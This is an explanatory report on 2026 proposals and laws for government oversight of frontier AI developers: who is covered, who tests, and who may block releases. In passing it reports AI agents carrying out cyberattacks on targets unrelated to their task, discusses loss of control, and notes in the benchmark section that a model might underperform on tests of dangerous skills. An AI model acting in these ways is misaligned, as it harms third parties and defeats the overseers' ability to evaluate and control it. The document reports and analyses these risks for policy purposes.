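# Government oversight of AI developers: who should be covered, who should test, and who may say no

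## What is the dispute about?

Government oversight of AI developers means the rules and institutions a state uses to find out what AI companies are building, check it for danger and, in some proposals, stop it. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies train. In 2026 the heads of several of those companies asked governments for rules that would bind them, and critics attacked the request for opposite reasons.

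Several of these requests came within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a US law and suggested that government should be able to block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an international pact to keep AI under human control. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the industry it regulates. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the makers of small custom models cannot. It also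 points out that safety advocates have long worried that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Sacks's objection applies only if the rules cover small developers, and the advocates' worry applies only if they don't. Both are therefore arguments about whom the rules should cover, which is one of three questions that people tend to conflate. The other two are who should do the checking and what the checkers may do if they find a problem.

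A proposal to limit AI can leave all of these questions unanswered. OpenAI's statement of 30 November leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers respect it, and what would happen to a developer that didn't, as Constantin (2026) noted the same day in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Two people could endorse the statement and still disagree about nearly every clause of a law to carry it out.

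There is wide disagreement about who should check AI systems. Sacks says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the job belongs to the developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and adds that Amodei is asking for a slower race while his company is winning it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders in September with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. They want government to set safety standards and independent auditors to check compliance, with both mandatory for the companies. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new regulation. He expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems, but he doesn't trust the laboratories to evaluate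 their own work either, and leans towards private testing bodies.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows this. The European Union's AI Act covers more models than any American state law, yet it lets developers evaluate their own models. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. None of the recent state bills, including Illinois's, includes a power to order a full shutdown, which California legislators had proposed in an earlier, much harsher bill.

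### Developers, deployers and models

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts it to use, as a bank does when it uses a model to answer customers. The same company is often both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT. Rules for frontier models fall mainly on the developer, who decides what goes into the model and can withhold it from release. Such laws in California and New York impose duties only on developers, according to CSIS.

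Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most frontier developers keep the weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that finds a fault in a model whose weights are secret can withdraw it or add a safeguard. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a check on one has to happen before publication to do much good.

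Open weights also make it harder to distinguish developers from deployers. A firm that downloads a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own documents) has deployed somebody else's model and, to a small extent, developed a new one. Many of the "small custom models" that worry Sacks are presumably made this way. The EU puts light transparency duties on fine-tuners.

Lawmakers need a way to tell frontier models from ordinary ones, and most have begun with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This differs from operations per second, which measure the speed of a chip. The main appeal of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

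### Four strengths of oversight

Disclosure is the mildest form of oversight. The company must publish certain facts, and other people decide what to make of them. A cereal maker, for example, must print the sugar content on the box but may use as much sugar as it likes. For AI, the central document is a safety framework, in which the developer describes the severe risks it looks for and what it does about them. Disclosure also includes incident reports. Under California's law, a developer normally has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

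Testing means running a product and recording what it does. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, has tested household electrical goods this way for generations, and Lorica would like to see something similar for AI. A tester might try to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or check whether it can break into a practice network. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A developer can still release a model after an alarming test result unless some other rule forbids it.

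An audit examines the company as well as its product. An AI auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, protected its model weights from theft and reported its incidents. If the auditor only checks a company against its own framework, the company can pass by writing an undemanding one. This is why ARI and its allies ask for government standards as well as audits. Auditors may also be lenient with companies that pay them. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings.

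Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. For example, nobody may drive alone until an examiner has passed them. A slow or understaffed authority therefore holds up a release just as a hostile one does. With disclosure, testing and audit, a release goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it. A power to block is slightly weaker than licensing, because the developer may proceed until the authority objects.

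The order ranks the forms by how much each would constrain a developer if it were compulsory. A voluntary audit may well constrain a company less than a compulsory label, and overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion about current American policy.

### Which harms the rules are for

Rules for frontier AI target a few kinds of disaster. Every American state bill that CSIS examined covers a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Most also cover loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The bills set a high threshold for catastrophe, which in the recent texts is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

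Automated AI research is a newer concern, which CSIS does not list among the risks that the state bills name. The worry is that AI systems will come to design their own successors with little or no human direction, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This harms nobody directly, but it could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them, and it would remove people who might notice a problem from the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Burnham calls the process "a dangerous tipping point" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

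These rules mostly leave out discrimination, fraud and harm to children, though these are far more common today than anything on the list above. The usual reason is that other law already covers them, or can. A lender who turns people away because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and a court can identify the lender, the victim and the loss. After an engineered epidemic, no company might be able to pay for the damage, so the rules have to apply to the developer beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar distinction. He could accept a single federal rule in place of state laws on deepfakes, content labelling or child safety, but he wants states to stay free to act on frontier safety.

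Europe chose a different division. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights to the list, and the incidents that developers must report include serious harm to a single person.

### From voluntary commitments to demands for law

American policy began with voluntary safety commitments, which seven leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, according to a White House announcement reproduced on the Longterm Wiki. OpenAI already publicly supported licensing powerful models at the time, so the requests of 2026 are less new than they look.

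California's legislature then tried to go much further with S.B. 1047, the bill with the shutdown power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about the rest.

The laws that did pass were milder. In 2025 the Trump administration opposed new AI rules, and Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Newsom signed S.B. 53, a transparency law, that September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December. Both laws require large developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophe. Earlier drafts of both had also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement.

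In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and the White House began considering government review of models before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that developers may decline to take part. The terms of the vetting were not public, and in September advocacy groups asked for them in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Ten days after the order, the government used export control law, which was written for other purposes, to bar people who are not US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

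Most of the demands for binding rules date from that summer and autumn. By 10 June, Amodei was calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block*). In July, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and scale its duties to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). OpenAI supported the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

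None of these federal proposals is law. This is how the main measures stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Date | Strongest step in it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Model evaluation, by the developer or an outsider | Law |
| California S.B. 53 | September 2025 | Disclosure | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Disclosure | Law |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 2026 | Outside evaluation | Law |
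| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | Government testing before release | Voluntary for developers |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Outside audit | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Independent audit | Bill in Congress |
| Cantwell's plan | October 2026 | Continuous independent testing | Proposal |
| Amodei's outline | November 2026 | Government power to block | Proposal |

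Binding American rules on frontier safety are therefore state rules, and all but the one in Illinois require only disclosure. A federal statute could strengthen these rules or preempt (override) them. The White House's legislative plan would preempt state law without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and so do ARI and its allies.

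In the meantime, the nearest thing to a national audit requirement is the White House accord. On 3 December the administration announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments are only pledges, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

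## What have AI developers asked governments to do?

Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry strictly in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Axios (2025) reports that he wanted an AI licensing agency and independent audits. But he had only a few systems in mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes a statement in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". The bar was power beyond that of any existing technology. The proposals of 2026 are less sweeping than a licensing agency, but they are all still limited to the most advanced systems.

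OpenAI had stopped asking for licences by March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI policy. It suggested instead that developers volunteer their models for review by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. In return, the federal government would shield them from state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

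Anthropic campaigned the same year for disclosure laws, supporting California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and later Illinois's S.B. 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he didn't ask for more. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. He preferred to make companies disclose what they found and to legislate further once the risks were clearer. By June 2026 he thought they were clear enough, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to other people's software.

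### Three designs for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint released on 3 June, came first. It revived the idea of compulsory testing, but without the licences. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend ways to reduce any danger it found, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

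The duty would begin only when CAISI had the expertise and staff to carry it out, and OpenAI wants Congress to provide the money. CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Underfunding CAISI would therefore not delay releases, but some models would reach the public without a government evaluation.

OpenAI also proposes checks between releases. Each large frontier developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was complying with the law. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments of the models a company uses only internally and of its progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would report to CAISI, which could then advise policymakers that stronger rules were needed. OpenAI also wants the government to use its buying power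 by keeping federal agencies from running frontier systems that nobody has evaluated.

A week later, on 10 June, Amodei published his essay and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a more detailed proposal. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. These developers would test their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a separate judgment of the risks. Anthropic suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, so that they don't depend on the companies they examine. It would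 like a government agency to be able to do the same work eventually.

In June, Amodei in effect asked for a government veto over model releases, while Anthropic's formal proposal would have accepted less, at least for a while. In his essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground, and wants government to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that he wanted Trump's executive order, then eight days old, to go further and make testing mandatory. In its framework, Anthropic agrees that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but offers several ways to do it and allows that lawmakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model".

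Demis Hassabis followed on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. The body would test models for national security risks together with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

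Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. This is close to what Trump's executive order already offered, but a different body would be in charge. In Hassabis's second stage, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He expects this stage to follow quickly but doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

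All three proposals target the most advanced models, but they differ on which developers to cover. Hassabis would cover a young company with a modest budget and a very capable model, because he looks only at what the model can do. Anthropic would cover such a company only if its revenue or research spending was also very large, though it concedes that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. OpenAI's blueprint refers to "the most capable frontier models" and leaves the exact criteria to policymakers.

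### Who decides when a test goes badly

The companies disagree most about what should happen after an alarming test result. Suppose an evaluator finds, three weeks before launch, that a new model would substantially help someone make a dangerous virus, but the developer disputes the finding and wants to launch anyway.

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the launch goes ahead. The developer has to publish the finding and explain itself, and may have to pay if harm follows, since OpenAI does not ask for a blanket exemption from liability. Publicity could be a strong deterrent, because few companies would want to explain to their customers why they ignored a government warning about a virus. But it would work least well on a company that cared little for its reputation or badly needed the revenue.

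Under Hassabis's plan, the developer could launch the model during the first, voluntary stage, even without having submitted it. In the later mandatory stage, the model would fail and stay off the American market. That stage amounts to licensing and is arguably stricter than anything Amodei asked for in June, although people usually describe Amodei as wanting the toughest rules.

Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's finding could trigger action by a government agency. Depending on which options lawmakers chose, the agency might ban the deployment on its own authority, ask a court to ban it, or only seek a fine. If lawmakers adopted the limits on discretion that Anthropic suggests, the agency could not act simply because its own officials thought a model too dangerous.

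Some of this disagreement is about competence. OpenAI argues that CAISI must first build up its expertise and credibility, and that Congress should add to its duties gradually. Hassabis also wants proof that the tests work before anyone has to pass them. Two years of accurate evaluations by CAISI or a standards body would satisfy his condition for a compulsory pass, but would not by themselves change OpenAI's position. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the release decision to the developer even after testing becomes compulsory, and it objects to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Amodei worries more about abuse than about incompetence. He acknowledges that officials might block a model out of political favouritism, and he wants to restrict the grounds on which they can act.

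### From releases to the pace of development

By September the companies' requests covered more than releases. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and depend on what a model can do. He wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misbehaviour, including during development. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, although OpenAI had said little in June about stopping.

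Lehane describes a compulsory alignment test before deployment as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, and doesn't ask Congress to impose one on every developer. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed such tests among OpenAI's demands, which made the request look slightly tougher than it was.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both problems can arise before a model is released, so the tests just before release that the June and July proposals mostly relied on would come too late to prevent them.

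He therefore asked for evaluators to work inside each frontier company, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks, with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of the other companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would meanwhile try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Unlike the FAA-style regulation he requested in June, which a company could obey without consulting its rivals, slowing the industry down would require companies to act together.

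Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Musk runs SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Their responses did not commit them to a particular law, however, and there was little such agreement in Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical of the talks, as were Democrats and safety groups, who said the result might leave the industry to police itself.

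The other large developers have mostly made promises about their own conduct. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed up to the White House's audit pledge, and Microsoft has agreed to testing by CAISI. Both arrangements are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of which binding rules the companies would accept.

On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI was preparing to campaign in Congress for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. Fuller statements followed on 30 November, after Democrats had won both houses.

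Amodei's outline of that day extends his June proposal to what developers do internally. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its sale. The June framework had asked developers to report on risky internal models, but its listed remedies, fines and limits on deployment, would not have stopped a training run. Under the new outline, embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement, and developers might have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

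Amodei also wants a limit on how fast the whole industry advances. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him as saying that government should block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic took a small step in this direction on its own. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

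A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which would limit AI's capability relative to people's. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

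OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is a convenient shared scale, but an evaluator can't tell from a good score whether a model would help with a virus.

In June, OpenAI left every release to the developer's judgment. By the end of November, it wanted developers to prove their safeguards before building anything more capable, which is close to Amodei's rule about thresholds. But Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to other laboratories and did not say who would enforce it. OpenAI has moved towards Amodei's position on when a developer should stop, but much less towards his position on who may order a developer to stop.

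The table sets out the summer proposals and what each company had added by the end of November.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Hassabis, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules cover? | Large frontier developers; CAISI tests only the most capable models | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP that also have large AI revenue or research spending | Any organisation whose model reaches set benchmark scores |
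| Who tests? | CAISI, and assessors that it certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who pays? | Government funds CAISI; developers hire their auditors | Government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators | Mostly industry |
| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | A government agency, perhaps only through a court; lawmakers could start with less | At first only the developer; later the standards body, by failing the model |
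| What happens to state law? | Federal law replaces it on frontier safety | It stays unless Congress passes equally strong rules, and then gives way only narrowly | Not addressed |
| Added by 30 November | Support for more state laws in the meantime; limits on capability, with no named enforcer | Power to block training and internal use; compulsory embedded evaluators; limits on pace | Support for an international pact on human control |

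### What would happen to state law

OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken positions on which level of government should make the rules. OpenAI's blueprint describes "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar safety laws, Congress turns them into a national law, and that law then preempts state laws on the same risks. States would remain free to legislate in other areas, such as the protection of children. This was a better offer than OpenAI's 2025 proposal, which sought relief from state rules in return for voluntary testing, because Congress would have to pass binding requirements before state laws were preempted.

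In September Lehane endorsed four more California bills, two of them about independent assessors and AI auditors, and said that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted. OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI could do. He didn't mention preemption, but OpenAI had probably not given up on it, because he still recommended the June blueprint, which includes it.

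Anthropic set a stricter condition from the start. In June it said Congress should leave state law alone unless a federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, Anthropic said, the federal law should override only state rules on the matters it covered, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and should not give companies that complied immunity from lawsuits. By November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law "in most areas", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

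OpenAI's support for state laws is also in tension with its president's political spending. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that Brockman helps to fund a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, which is campaigning to preempt state AI laws. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's policy, but they gave state legislators who heard Lehane's endorsement in September some reason to question whether it would last.

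## How does a law decide which developers it covers?

The companies' proposals would cover different developers mainly because they use different criteria. A law can base coverage on the computation used to build a model, how much the developer earns or spends, or tests of what the model can do, or it can let a regulator name developers one by one. Each law passed so far combines two of these criteria.

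California's S.B. 53 provides criteria for comparing these tests. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its page on that review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what it must take into account. Developers should be able to tell before training begins whether the law will apply to them. The definitions should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to check the result. A test should also identify the models that could cause a catastrophe, which the convenient tests tend to do worst.

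### Training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

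A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 3.6 × 10²⁵. The smaller model falls below the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ and the larger one exceeds it. Both are well below the 10²⁶ threshold that American laws use. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it.

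Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes too much time and money to happen by accident. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would take about a month, and the run would cost about $140 million at a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Training compute is therefore a simple measure for developers to use, and they can know in advance whether a run will cross the threshold.

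Outsiders have a harder time knowing how much compute a model used. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable models, and in May 2026 it listed only three above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS, which reports this count, puts about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. No Anthropic or Google model is in the top group, presumably because outsiders lack the figures rather than because the models are small.

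Even people who have the figures can misapply the formula. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the calculation should count only those. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's upper threshold, but the correct answer is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. DeepSeek built R1, the cheap reasoning model that startled American legislators in January 2025, on top of V3.

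Reinforcement learning also makes computation harder to estimate. After a model has learned from text, its developer may give it problems and reward good answers. The model can write thousands of tokens in a single attempt, and the developer discards many of the attempts, so the size of the original data set no longer indicates how much computation took place. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act account for this better than the formula does, because they count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run. But a developer often continues reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, so it may expect to stay below the threshold and finish above it.

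None of the laws counts inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. With no change to its weights, a model may solve problems in an hour that it can't solve in ten seconds. Users can therefore make a model more capable after the developer has finished counting its compute.

Distillation opens a wider gap, because the computation that produced a large model doesn't count toward the total for a small model trained on its answers. The small model still picks up much of the large one's skill, at a fraction of the cost. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate, lower threshold for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature dropped it. CSIS suggests that lawmakers realised other techniques might also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. That is a fair objection, but the final law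 misses distilled models as well.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue meets California's practical criteria better than any other measure. It is a simple number, a company knows its figure for last year, and the figure is public if the company is listed on a stock exchange. But revenue has very little to do with danger, and mostly indicates whether a company can afford compliance staff.

A developer's duties can depend on which revenue the law counts. California, New York and Illinois count the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from any kind of business. A car maker that trained one very large model would therefore face the heaviest duties because of its car sales. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, so it would not cover the car maker unless the company also spent heavily on AI research. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold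 nothing would have no revenue, and the three states would apply only their lighter duties to it, whatever it was building.

A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but only if meeting either the spending or the revenue threshold is enough, as in Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to meet both for its two higher tiers. The middle tier's revenue minimum is low, at $50 million over three years, but a laboratory with no product would still fall short of it.

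Spending is harder to measure than revenue, because somebody has to decide whether a new data centre is for research or for serving customers. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by listing the activities that count, such as training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company's accountants classify them. The public still cannot see a private company's spending.

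Some legislators have tried using the cost of training instead. New York's act originally covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final text drops the cost threshold, which was probably wise because a fixed sum buys more computation every year. If the price of computation halved, the $140 million run described above would cost $70 million, and the law would no longer cover the model even though it was no safer.

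A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million in compute on a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the aim is to reach cheap models like R1, whose final training run reportedly cost about $6 million but followed hundreds of experiments.

### Benchmark scores and designation

Hassabis's benchmarks directly measure a model's capabilities, which the other tests only estimate. A distilled model that scores high enough is covered even if it cost little to train. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

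A model can't be scored on a benchmark until it exists, so a law that relies on benchmark scores can't impose duties on a developer during its first large training run. Amodei's worries since September have been largely about what happens before release. Scores also depend on how long the model may reason and which tools it may use, so the standards body would have to set those conditions too.

A developer might also prefer a low score. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and he may be right while testing is voluntary. But once a frontier-class model must pass a test before anyone can sell it in the United States, a company with a borderline model has a reason to make it look slightly less capable. Hassabis says the standards body should develop its own secret tests to stop developers from training for a high score, but secrecy helps less against a model that has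 learned to do badly on anything resembling a test of dangerous skills.

Hassabis also leaves open whether the threshold should rise with the best models or stay at a fixed level of danger. He wants the benchmarks updated, perhaps quarterly at first, "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If the threshold rises, a model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 may no longer be frontier-class in 2028, although it could help just as much. If the threshold stays fixed, more and more developers will meet it, including the start-ups and universities that Hassabis wants to exempt.

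Letting a regulator designate developers or models avoids relying on fixed numbers. The European AI Office can place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's upper level if it judges that the model poses a systemic risk. This addresses Newsom's complaint about S.B. 1047 that small models might prove as dangerous as large ones. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a similar power from S.B. 53, which would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, and replaced it with the yearly recommendations.

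Designation gives developers little notice, because they can't know in advance what an official will decide. The official also has to find out about a dangerous model from a company that has few or no reporting duties. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may well have downloaded it by then. An official can also designate a company for bad reasons, which is the kind of favouritism Amodei wants to guard against.

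### What each tier has to do

The table gives the thresholds, the main duties and the position in early December 2026. Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Rule | Who is in each tier | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Frontier developer: trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Short report on each new model; incident reports; whistleblower protection | In force |
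| | Large frontier developer: also had revenue above $500 million last year | Safety framework; published summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tiers | Similar, without whistleblower protection; large developers also register and share the regulator's costs | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Same two tiers | Similar to California; large developers also register, pay fees and hire an auditor every year | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
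| EU AI Act | Lower level: 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation; copyright policy | Law |
| | Upper level: 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer: more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model; incident reports | Bill in the House |
| | Large: also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Framework that meets federal minimums; yearly audit; registration | Bill in the House |
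| | Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed private evaluator | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Testing; published risk reports; independent evaluation; security programme | Proposal |
| Hassabis's plan | Any organisation whose model reaches the benchmark scores | Voluntary testing at first; later, a compulsory pass | Proposal |

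The three state laws share their definitions almost word for word. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, which has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Illinois followed in early July, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the Illinois law's main advance on the other two.

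Frontier developers below the $500 million line have fairly light duties. When they release a model, they must publish facts such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework and publish summaries of what their risk assessments found.

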